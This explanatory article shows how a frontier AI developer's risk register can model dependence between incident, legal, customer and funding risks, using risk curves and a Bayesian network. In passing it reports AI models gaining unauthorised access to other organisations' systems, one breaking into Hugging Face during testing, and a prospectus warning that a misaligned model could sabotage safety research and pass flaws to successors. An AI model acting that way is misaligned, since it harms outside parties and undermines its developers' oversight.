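# Modelling correlated risks in a frontier AI developer's risk register

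## What a risk register records, and what it misses when risks are listed separately

A risk register is a list of the events that could harm an organisation, each with a likelihood, a size of loss, an owner and a response. Companies and government agencies keep registers to decide which dangers to spend money on first. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces many such risks. Its model may cause serious harm, a court may hold the company liable, a rival may take its customers, and investors may decline to pay for the next round of computing.

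These events tend to come together. After a serious incident, some of the injured sue, some customers leave, and investors who have read about both may withhold their money. A standard register nevertheless gives each event its own line, with no column for how one event raises the chance of another. Modelling correlated risks means working out that missing information and using it. The exact term for what is loosely called correlation is dependence, meaning any relation in which learning that one event happened changes the chance of another. Strictly, correlation is a single number from -1 to 1 that measures one kind of dependence.

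### What goes into a register

Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out a risk register template for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*. They wrote it for cybersecurity, but its twelve columns would suit almost any risk. Three columns identify the risk with an identifier, a description and a category. Another three give its likelihood, its impact, and an exposure rating that combines the two. The other six record the type, cost and content of the response, who is responsible for the risk, its priority and its current status.

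They want each description to run from cause to effect. "I'm worried about floods" is too little to analyse. A usable entry would describe, for example, how a hurricane could drive a storm surge into the data centre and ruin the file servers, and how the business would lose revenue while it was down. They also want every likelihood in the register to cover the same period, because a 10% chance this year is not comparable with a 10% chance this decade.

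Many organisations rate likelihood and impact with words such as "low" and "high", then look up the pair in a grid that gives an overall rating. An unlikely event with a severe impact might be rated "moderate". The UK's National Risk Register uses such a grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The grid is quick to use and doesn't require experience with probabilities. Quinn, Chua and colleagues prefer numbers where an organisation can get them, in which case exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability.

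Large organisations keep several risk registers and merge them. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff combine the registers, put the entries on a common scale and pick out the most important ones for senior leaders. In an AI company, this step brings together the lawyers' list of claims and the finance team's list of funding risks, so it is the natural time to check whether the two are related.

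### Risk to the developer and risk to society

Whoever fills in the loss column must first decide whose losses to record, and two international standards differ on this. ISO 31000, which covers organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company means its own objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, chiefly harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) borrows the structure of ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content. Touzet and colleagues find ISO 31000 less relevant to their purpose because the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society. Most AI risk modelling also focuses on harm to society, estimating, for example, the chance that criminals use a model in a large cyberattack.

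A developer's risk register records the money the developer would lose, so the size of an event there can differ greatly from its size in an analysis of harm to other people. If an attacker uses a company's model to shut down hospitals, the attack may cost others tens of billions of dollars, but the company's register includes only its own losses from court judgments, regulatory action and departing customers. A failed funding round, by contrast, can put a company out of business without injuring anyone.

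Regulators have concentrated on harm to society. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights combined with the severity of that harm, and that neither the legislator nor the European Commission has set a method for calculating it. The detail for the most advanced models is in a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*. Developers that sign the Code must write risk scenarios, model them with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate probability and severity for at least these four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They may present the estimates in a grid. They must also consider whether one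 risk can trigger others, and judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but they can choose how to get from the separate risks to the overall one, provided they justify the choice. The Code's equivalent of the register's owner column is a requirement to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that same month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

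California's Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. Neither the European Code nor the Californian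 law requires a company to model its own lawsuits, customers or funding, although any penalty it pays for breaking such rules is a loss that belongs in its own register.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

The standard definition of risk in engineering comes from nuclear safety. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk analysis consists of answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? They defined risk as the whole table of answers, in which each line is a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, probability and damage.

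Kaplan and Garrick thought the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading. A 5% chance of losing $20 billion and a 50% chance of losing $2 billion both come to $1 billion, yet a company that can easily pay $2 billion may not survive losing $20 billion. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. This produces what they called the risk curve, which gives the chance of losing each amount or more. Quinn, Chua and colleagues recommend the same curve, which they call a loss exceedance curve, and illustrate it with an imaginary organisation that has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. A point at the far end of such a curve gives a tail probability, which is the chance that the year's total loss reaches a stated large amount.

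A risk register looks much like Kaplan and Garrick's table, with a description, a likelihood and an impact on each line. The one difference is that their scenarios must be mutually exclusive, a condition they state in a footnote, whereas register entries can occur together. A company can lose both a lawsuit and its customers, and drawing a risk curve requires knowing how often both would happen in the same year.

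### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The likelihood column of a register holds marginal probabilities. A marginal probability is the chance of one event, taken without regard to any other. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. A joint probability is the chance that two or more events all happen in the same period. For two events A and B, one formula connects them:

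P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Quinn, Chua and colleagues mention a company whose register lists an outage of its website and an outage of its customer help desk. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening in a year. If the outages are independent, the probability that both happen is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But if both services run from one data centre, and the help desk has an 80% chance of going down in a year when the website does, the joint probability is 10% × 80%, or 8%, even though both register entries still read 10%.

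Two events are independent when the conditional probability equals the marginal one, as in the first case. Their joint probability is the product of their marginal probabilities only if they are independent. In the second case, the outages are dependent because the website and help desk share a data centre, although neither outage causes the other. Dependence is symmetric, so learning that the help desk has failed also raises the probability of a website outage.

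### The example register

The four-line register below is invented and covers one year. Its figures were chosen to be easy to work with.

| Risk | Kind | Chance in the year | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Technical | 10% | $4bn | $0.4bn |
| Judgment | Legal | 10% | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Customer loss | Competitive | 20% | $10bn | $2.0bn |
| Funding failure | Financial | 5% | $20bn | $1.0bn |
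| Expected loss | | | | $3.9bn |

"Incident" means a serious safety failure involving one of the developer's models, "judgment" a large court award against the developer, "customer loss" the departure of major customers to competitors, and "funding failure" the collapse of a planned funding round. Each event happens at most once, each loss is a fixed sum, and the losses from different events add up. A real register would also list an owner and a response for each risk. It would need to allow for events that nobody thought of, and Kaplan and Garrick suggest doing this with a final category called "other" that has its own probability.

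A 5% chance of funding failure expresses a degree of confidence, because no developer has centuries of records from which to calculate how often funding fails. Kaplan and Garrick call this degree of confidence a "probability" and reserve "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. They define the scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives funding failure a 5% chance is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower while blindfolded.

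The expected loss is probability times loss, summed over the risks, which comes to $3.9 billion for this register. Calculating the tail requires the probability of each combination of events. The four events can combine in sixteen ways, from none occurring to all four occurring, and these combinations are mutually exclusive, as Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios must be. If the four risks are independent, multiplying the individual probabilities gives the probability of each combination, and the risk curve is as follows.

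| Total loss of at least | What has to happen | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| $4bn | Any of the four | 38.4% |
| $10bn | Customer loss or funding failure | 24% |
| $20bn | Funding failure | 5% |
| $30bn | Customer loss and funding failure | 1% |
| $35bn | Judgment, customer loss and funding failure | 0.1% |
| $39bn | All four | 0.01% |

The most important line is the one for $35 billion. Losses can reach that level in a year only if the judgment, customer loss and funding failure all happen, with or without an incident. All four losses total $39 billion, and the incident is the only one of $4 billion or less, so without any one of the other three the total would be below $35 billion. If those three are independent, the chance that all of them happen in a given year is 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%, or one year in a thousand.

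### Why expected loss adds up and the tail does not

In a hypothetical run of a thousand such years, incidents happen in 100 years and cost $400 billion in total. Judgments happen in 100 and cost $500 billion, customer losses in 200 and cost $2,000 billion, and funding failures in 50 and cost $1,000 billion. Together they cost $3,900 billion, an average of $3.9 billion a year. This total doesn't depend on which events fall in the same year. For example, the 50 funding failures could fall in any 50 of the thousand years without changing it.

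Let I, J, C and F each equal 1 if the incident, judgment, customer loss or funding failure, respectively, happens and 0 if it does not. The year's total loss in billions of dollars is 4I + 5J + 10C + 20F. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, and the average of each variable is the marginal probability of its event, such as 0.1 for I. So the expected loss is 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.05 = 3.9, however the risks depend on each other.

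The tail probability is the share of years in which the company loses $35 billion or more, and shuffling the events between years can change it a great deal. A loss that large requires a judgment, customer loss and funding failure in the same year. If the three are independent, this happens on average in one year of the thousand, or 0.1%. If investors withdraw only in years when the company has already lost both a major case and its main customers, all 50 funding failures coincide with the other two events and the probability is 5%. It cannot be higher, because funding failure itself occurs in only 5% of years. If the three events never coincide, the probability is zero. The register's entries and the expected loss are the same in all these cases.

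The register therefore shows only that the chance of a $35 billion year is between zero and 5%. The 0.1% figure depends on assuming the risks are independent, an assumption the risk team may not have noticed making. For a developer, that figure is fairly clearly too low, because lawsuits, departing customers and nervous investors tend to follow from the same bad news, but it is unclear how far off it is. To make a better estimate, the team needs to know how one event leads to another, which a diagram of causes and effects can show.

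How much this matters depends on the use. A finance team that wants an average yearly cost can use $3.9 billion and ignore dependence between the risks. If the same team wants to know how likely the company is to run out of cash, the average is of little help, and the team needs the tail of the distribution of total cost.

### What a grid of separate cells leaves out

On a small likelihood-by-impact grid, the example register looks like this.

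| | Loss up to $5bn | Over $5bn, up to $15bn | Over $15bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance over 15% | | Customer loss | |
| Chance over 5%, up to 15% | Incident, judgment | | |
| Chance up to 5% | | | Funding failure |

Only a risk's own marginal probability and loss determine its place on the grid, so the grid is the same whether the three largest losses always occur together or never do. Finer bands or exact percentages would not change this. The $35 billion year has no cell because it combines several entries, and the grid places entries one at a time. The incident would also probably rank last, since it has the smallest expected loss of the four, even if incidents caused most of the judgments and customer losses.

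The four risks can occur in sixteen combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 100%, so specifying them all takes fifteen independent numbers. The register contains only four, and assuming that the risks are independent implicitly sets the other eleven. Touzet and colleagues observe that published AI risk estimates similarly tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events.

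Quinn, Chua and colleagues suggest addressing this within the register. If it lists a website outage and a help-desk outage, they say, it may need a third entry for both at once. Risk managers should also look for cascades, in which one event triggers a second and perhaps a third. This is good advice for one or two combinations that a company particularly fears, but it is impractical as a general method because four risks have eleven combinations of two or more, and twenty risks have over a million. The new entries also double-count losses. An entry for judgment, customer loss and funding failure together, with a probability of 0.1% and a loss of $35 billion, would add $35 million of expected loss that the three single entries already contain.

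Someone also has to estimate the probability for the new line. The head of the legal department can advise on judgments and the finance director on funding, but no one specialises in the chance that both events occur together with a loss of customers. If the risk team multiplies the three marginal probabilities, it gets 0.1% again. That calculation assumes the risks are independent, even though this is the only line meant to record how they depend on each other.

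## Listing the risks and tracing how one leads to another

The risk team starts by defining each event precisely enough that two people looking back on the year would agree on whether it happened. Without these definitions, a finance director and a head of legal cannot usefully discuss how often a court judgment and a funding failure fall in the same year. The team then works out which events make others more likely, and how.

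### Defining events so that they can be counted

Every event needs a date that puts it in a single year. Hackers might break into a system in December and go unnoticed until March, so the team needs a rule, such as dating a break-in to the day the company discovers it.

The register also needs to state how much harm, or how much cost to the company, makes an incident serious. Financial Express reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has told investors that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Without a stated threshold, one risk manager might record four serious incidents and another none, and both could defend their answer.

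*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an extremely precise scenario from the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and 100 pounds of TNT, at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. A register entry covers a whole class of events, so it doesn't need to give an exact place. But the insurers could not have estimated their losses from "a terrorist attack in a large city", and "a serious AI incident" is just as vague.

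Two entries must not describe the same event. If a register lists both "cyberattack" and "theft of a model", a hacker stealing a model counts under both entries, which is different from two separate events happening in the same year. Carpenter and colleagues point out that standard probability theory needs events that someone can describe and that exclude each other. The sixteen combinations of the example register's four risks are clear only if the risks themselves are clear.

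The last requirement is to count each loss once. Legal costs are most often counted twice, because teams include them in the cost of both the incident and the judgment. Suppose a team did this with $1 billion of legal costs, raising the cost of the incident in the example register from $4 billion to $5 billion. The expected loss would rise by only $0.1 billion, but a year with only an incident and a judgment would appear to cost $10 billion instead of $9 billion. The risk curve would then overstate the chance of losing at least $10 billion, and the error would be larger if the risks were dependent. That chance would rise from 24% to 24.8% if the risks were independent, but from 24% to 31.6% if every judgment followed an incident and the other two risks stayed independent.

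This mistake is easy to make when one event leads to another, because people estimating the cost of an incident tend to include everything that would follow, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The simplest remedy is to record each loss only on the line it belongs to and show how the lines connect in a diagram. Definitions for the example register might read as follows; the thresholds, like the rest of the register, are invented.

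| Risk | Counts if, between 1 January and 31 December | Loss includes | Loss leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A model contributes to harm so serious that the developer withdraws it | Investigation, repairs, retraining | Court awards, departing customers |
| Judgment | A court orders the developer to pay at least $1bn | The award and the legal fees | Repairs to the model |
| Customer loss | Customers who supplied at least 10% of last year's revenue move to competitors | Profit lost on their business | Any effect on investors |
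| Funding failure | Investors abandon a planned round | Cancelled projects, emergency borrowing | Profit lost on departing customers |

The one-year period suits some of these events better than others. Customers can leave within weeks of an incident, while a court may take years to reach a judgment. A team could use a longer period, or it could count a legal loss in the year when the company sets money aside for it. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses by May 2026, partly because of complaints about sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The example register lets an incident lead to a judgment in the same year, although judgments usually take longer.

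### Company filings as lists of risks

Companies keep their risk registers private. The fullest public lists of what could go wrong are in the prospectus that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, and in the annual report, called a 10-K, that it must file after that.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned of catastrophes that any advanced model might cause, while SpaceX concentrated on its own product, particularly Grok's "Spicy" mode. SpaceX connected that mode to reputational harm, regulatory scrutiny and litigation in a passage that MLex reproduces. It also mentioned a possible backlash from users and advertisers, but apparently not public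 opposition to AI in general, as Gizmodo observes. OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed confidentially in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, and plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

The largest study of AI risks in annual reports is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025). They searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for AI keywords. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read the 2024 reports of 50 companies: 10 of the largest technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences. On average, a report had 11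 sentences about legal risks from AI, 8 about competitive risks, 5 about risks to society and 2 about reputation.

These counts are useful for checking that a register has no missing category, but less useful for finding links, because they don't measure how often a company connects a legal risk to a competitive one. Reputation has the fewest sentences, yet it is often the link between an incident and the loss of customers. The two researchers agreed least about which sentences described competitive risks. Their score was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for legal risks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Competitive risk" is evidently a loose term even for researchers who wrote a guide to it, which is another reason to define customer loss by a share of revenue.

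A second study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), looked beyond annual reports to company websites, AI policies and other documents. It examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample, drawn in December 2025, left out several leading developers because they were not publicly listed, so the study is better evidence about large companies in general than about frontier AI developers.

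Published risk factors are useful as a checklist, but they are a poor guide to what will happen. A company publishes them partly to protect itself, since an investor who loses money has a weaker case if the company warned of the danger. CNA's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* makes this point and adds that a company need not expect the outcomes it lists. Companies therefore have an incentive to mention everything, so the length of a section reflects legal caution as well as danger. Anthropic listed its own candour as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Much of the wording is also generic. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in all three of their groups, though they did not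 measure how much.

The filings also don't give probabilities or rank the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but the prospectus gives no probability for that risk or for any ordinary one. When a company writes that one event "could" lead to another, a risk team learns the direction of a possible link but not its strength.

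### Risks that nobody has listed

A risk team that copies its list from filings will also copy the filings' gaps. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events see only the first group. Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for moving events from the third group to the second.

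One team writes detailed scenarios, as the terrorism programme did for Atlanta. A separate team of insurance underwriters, who specialise in pricing rare losses, then estimates how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and the teams repeat the process as the technology changes. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to be independent and several categories of risk to go through the process in parallel. They also want the scenarios to explain in detail how the harm came about and what might have stopped it.

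That last request makes the method helpful for finding dependence between risks. A sentence such as "a model causes a serious incident" describes no consequences. In a more detailed scenario, a model deletes patient records at a hospital chain in March, the chain cancels its contract in April, and a planned share sale opens in May. To write this, the writer has to decide who reacts, to what, and how quickly. Each decision suggests an arrow between risks or gives a reason to doubt one.

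The case for the method rests on a mathematical model in which, under certain assumptions about cost, the method gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying only on observed events. Its proponents think it could also restrain pessimism, because writing out an implausible scenario in full can expose how many unlikely steps it needs. It is less clear whether underwriters can price an AI scenario with any accuracy, because they have long records of hurricanes and house fires but almost none of AI catastrophes.

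### Common causes and chains

Once the team has listed the risks, it can ask why two of them might occur together. The four main sources of dependence are a common cause, a chain from one risk to the next, a feedback loop, and exposure that the whole industry shares.

Two events have a common cause when one fact makes both more likely and neither event causes the other. Anthropic describes such a cause in its prospectus. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company warned that a misaligned model could therefore undermine the research, introduce weaknesses into Anthropic's systems, and affect the training of future models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that models could also copy flaws into their successors in ways that are hard to detect. A register might list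 a security breach and a failed safety test on separate lines with different owners, even though a single flaw in one model could produce both.

A business partner can also be a common cause of several risks. Yeni Şafak notes that Google and Amazon each own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. If either lost confidence in the company, that could affect its funding, computing and sales in the same month. A register organised by department would list these as three unrelated entries.

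In a chain, the first event helps to cause the second. The clearest example in Anthropic's prospectus is a warning, summarised by NDTV Profit, that slow growth could leave the company short of cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. This could happen because customers pay largely according to how much they use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. For example, a hypothetical developer with $60 billion of revenue and $50 billion of fixed payments for computing has $10 billion left for everything else, including salaries. If customers use its models a fifth less, revenue falls by $12 billion to $48 billion, which is $2 billion less than the computing payments alone.

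A leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus showed computing commitments of about $518 billion over a decade, and the company owed about 80% of that whether or not customers used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). The amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, Financial Express reports. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, and five customers provided about a quarter of the revenue in the first nine months of the year. Many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. But the company also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which the newsletter thezvi stresses in its reading of the prospectus. With reserves of that size,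 a bad quarter would not by itself cause a funding failure. At a smaller developer with the same contracts relative to its revenue, far fewer steps would lead from one to the other.

To tell a chain from a common cause, the team can imagine preventing the first event and ask whether the second becomes less likely. If Anthropic kept all its customers, it would be less likely to run short of cash, so losing customers and running short of cash form a chain. Repairing a security breach but leaving the flawed model in place would not make a failed safety test any less likely, so the breach and the failed test have a common cause in the model. The team needs this distinction to decide where to spend money, because preventing the first event in a chain also makes the later ones less likely, while for events with a common cause the company has to deal with the cause.

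### Loops and exposure shared by the industry

Some chains of risks form loops. A developer that is losing ground to competitors may shorten its safety testing to release a model sooner. Shorter testing makes an incident more likely, and an incident can drive customers away, which gives the developer even more reason to hurry. Anthropic's prospectus describes most parts of this loop, though not the loop as a whole. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and that it might discover some of a model's capabilities only after release, when they could cause an incident or force an expensive withdrawal. A late release would also be costly, since Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months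 old.

There is less direct evidence that competition shortens testing. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, has said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure is one reason developers push ahead despite the dangers, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His opinion is informed, but it concerns motives and doesn't establish how much testing, if any, developers have cut. Saeri and colleagues found that almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged the danger of racing at the expense of safety, although the experts they had surveyed ranked it among the most severe AI risks.

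An event cannot cause itself, so the team has to spread a loop over time. This year's customer loss leads to shorter testing next year, which raises the chance of an incident that year. A register that covers a single year includes only the part from incident to customer loss, so the team has to remember the rest of the loop when it updates the incident's probability.

The fourth source lies outside the company. Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even one its own models did not cause, could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News. The whole industry also depends on a few suppliers. Most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, chiefly at TSMC, so an earthquake or blockade there would hit every developer at once. Developers also share a dependence on investors. Yeni Şafak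 describes a fear at the International Monetary Fund that if AI is less profitable than expected, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will not arrive, all at the same time.

Shared exposure resembles a common cause but affects competition differently. Customers can leave a developer that has an incident, but they have nowhere better to go when a chip shortage affects every developer. A rival's incident could bring a developer both new customers and new regulation, so the team should work out whether each event raises or lowers each risk, and not assume that every bad event raises them all. Developers have little influence over these causes, so they usually hold more cash or use more suppliers instead of trying to prevent the event.

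### Checking the links against real cases

Grok offers the best-documented test of how an incident leads to legal and market consequences. It produced large numbers of sexualised images in late 2025 and early 2026, and investigations followed in several countries. SpaceX told investors that these could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past", as CNA reports. That last clause is stronger evidence than most of the risk section because it describes something that has happened. SpaceX has also set aside $500 million.

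However, this well-known incident, with its legal consequences still unresolved, did not cause a funding failure. SpaceX shares rose 19% on their first day of trading in June 2026, according to Business Today, and the company raised a record sum. The case is weak evidence about other developers, because SpaceX's large rocket business may have reassured investors in a way that a company selling only AI could not. But it shows that an arrow stands for a raised probability, not an inevitable result.

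Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is a test of whether legal trouble leads to lost customers. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and the company has asked for a rehearing. According to Nolan, it warned investors that the conflict could make customers delay or forgo purchases however the litigation ends. Government contracts had brought in less than 2% of revenue, so the danger was mainly that commercial customers would leave too. It is hard to tell from total revenue whether any did, since revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third and nobody knows what it would have been without the dispute. Growth did slow, but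 thezvi attributes this mostly to Anthropic's models comparing poorly with OpenAI's at the time.

Government action can also follow a release directly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, The Next Web reports. The industry analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a chilling effect on research, and the article raises the possibility that OpenAI would hesitate over its own releases. Such hesitation would be an example of shared exposure, though it was a prediction rather than an observed delay.

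OpenAI did hold back a model later in the year, but gave a different reason. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore attributed the decision to a technical failing found before release, not to an incident, lawsuit or government order. The case supports an arrow from technical problems to competitive ones, because a delayed product gives rivals time. It also counts against treating the loop as automatic, because OpenAI chose the delay despite strong competitive pressure.

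Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after families sued it over the deaths of users who were minors. It had once been valued at more than $1 billion, as Futurism reported. These events follow the order of the chain, but that doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, since the company could have run out of money because its product cost too much to operate. In a US bankruptcy, an executive normally files a sworn statement explaining why the company failed. A risk team should take the cause from that statement rather than from headlines, while bearing in mind that the executive also has an interest in how the failure is explained. The case also shows a weakness in the definition of a judgment. A register that counts only awards of $1 billion or more would miss lawsuits that frighten investors long before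 a court awards anything.

The cases support the arrows out of an incident more firmly than the arrows into a funding failure. They are also a biased sample, because incidents that had no further consequences get little coverage. According to City AM, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during testing one of its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To find out how often incidents lead to judgments, a team needs to count cases like that one, whatever followed, as well as the famous ones.

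### The arrows in the example register

Four events have twelve possible arrows, one in each direction between every pair. The example register uses four of them.

- Incident → judgment
- Incident → customer loss
- Judgment → funding failure
- Customer loss → funding failure

People harmed in an incident may sue and win, and customers may leave for a competitor whose model they think is safer. Either event can put investors off, because a large judgment uses up cash they meant for growth, and losing customers leaves the developer with computing bills that its revenue no longer covers.

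The judgment and the customer loss share a cause, the incident, so they are dependent even though no arrow joins them. Each path from the incident to the funding failure is a chain. The diagram covers a single year, so it leaves out the loop from customer loss back to the next incident. It also has no event for an industry-wide shock, such as a market fall that drives away customers and investors together. A developer that relies on a few chip suppliers or a few large investors would probably want to add one.

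Every missing arrow is an assumption that someone should be able to defend. Leaving out the arrow from incident to funding failure assumes that an incident affects investors' decisions only through the court judgments and lost customers it causes. If investors would withdraw at the first news report, the diagram needs that arrow. Similarly, it needs an arrow from judgment to lost customers if customers might leave because of a judgment unrelated to an incident, such as one in a copyright case. The example leaves both arrows out to keep the later calculations short.

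The register's figures limit how much the arrows can explain. Incidents happen in 10% of years and customer losses in 20%, so even if every incident drove customers away, at least half of all customer losses would have another cause, such as a cheaper competitor or tighter budgets. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that companies had begun to question what they spend on AI by the time Anthropic first filed for its listing. Judgments have the same 10% probability as incidents, so every judgment could follow an incident, or none could. The register needs a conditional probability for each arrow to show how often one risk leads to another.

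## Drawing causes and effects as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a loop-free diagram of causes and effects, with a table of conditional probabilities for each event. The four arrows in the example register already form the diagram, so the risk team only has to add the tables. The team can then calculate the probability of any combination of the four events, including the combination that costs the company $35 billion.

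### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each event in the network is a node, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, set out what the tables must contain. An event with no arrows into it needs only its marginal probability. Any other event needs one row for every combination of its causes. The example register has these tables:

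| Event | Situation | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Any year | 10% |
| Judgment | Incident | 50% |
| Judgment | No incident | 5.6% |
| Customer loss | Incident | 60% |
| Customer loss | No incident | 15.6% |
| Funding failure | Both judgment and customer loss | 50% |
| Funding failure | One of the two | 10% |
| Funding failure | Neither | 1.17% |

The team has to supply the two 50% figures, the 60% and the lower 10%, from records or by asking experts. The other conditional probabilities follow from the register. Incidents happen in 10% of years and half of them lead to a judgment, so an incident and a judgment occur together in 5% of years. In the register, judgments have a 10% chance overall, so the other 5% fall in the 90% of years without an incident. The chance of a judgment in a year without an incident is therefore 5 divided by 90, or 5.6%. The same reasoning gives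 15.6% for customer loss and 1.17% for funding failure.

These tables are enough to find every joint probability. With I, J, C and F standing for the four events, this rule holds for any four events at all:

P(I, J, C, F) = P(I) × P(J given I) × P(C given I, J) × P(F given I, J, C)

Used in full, it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, the same fifteen that the sixteen combinations require. Each missing arrow removes a condition. The diagram has no arrow from judgment to customer loss and none from incident to funding failure, so the rule shortens to:

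P(I, J, C, F) = P(I) × P(J given I) × P(C given I) × P(F given J, C)

The joint probability factorises into one term per event. This shorter rule needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, and the register's marginal probabilities fix four of them. That leaves five to estimate, or four here, because the example gives funding failure the same 10% chance after a judgment alone as after a customer loss alone.

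### The example worked in full

The first thing to check is that the network agrees with the register. For the two events that follow directly from an incident:

- Judgment: 10% × 50% + 90% × 5.6% = 10%
- Customer loss: 10% × 60% + 90% × 15.6% = 20%

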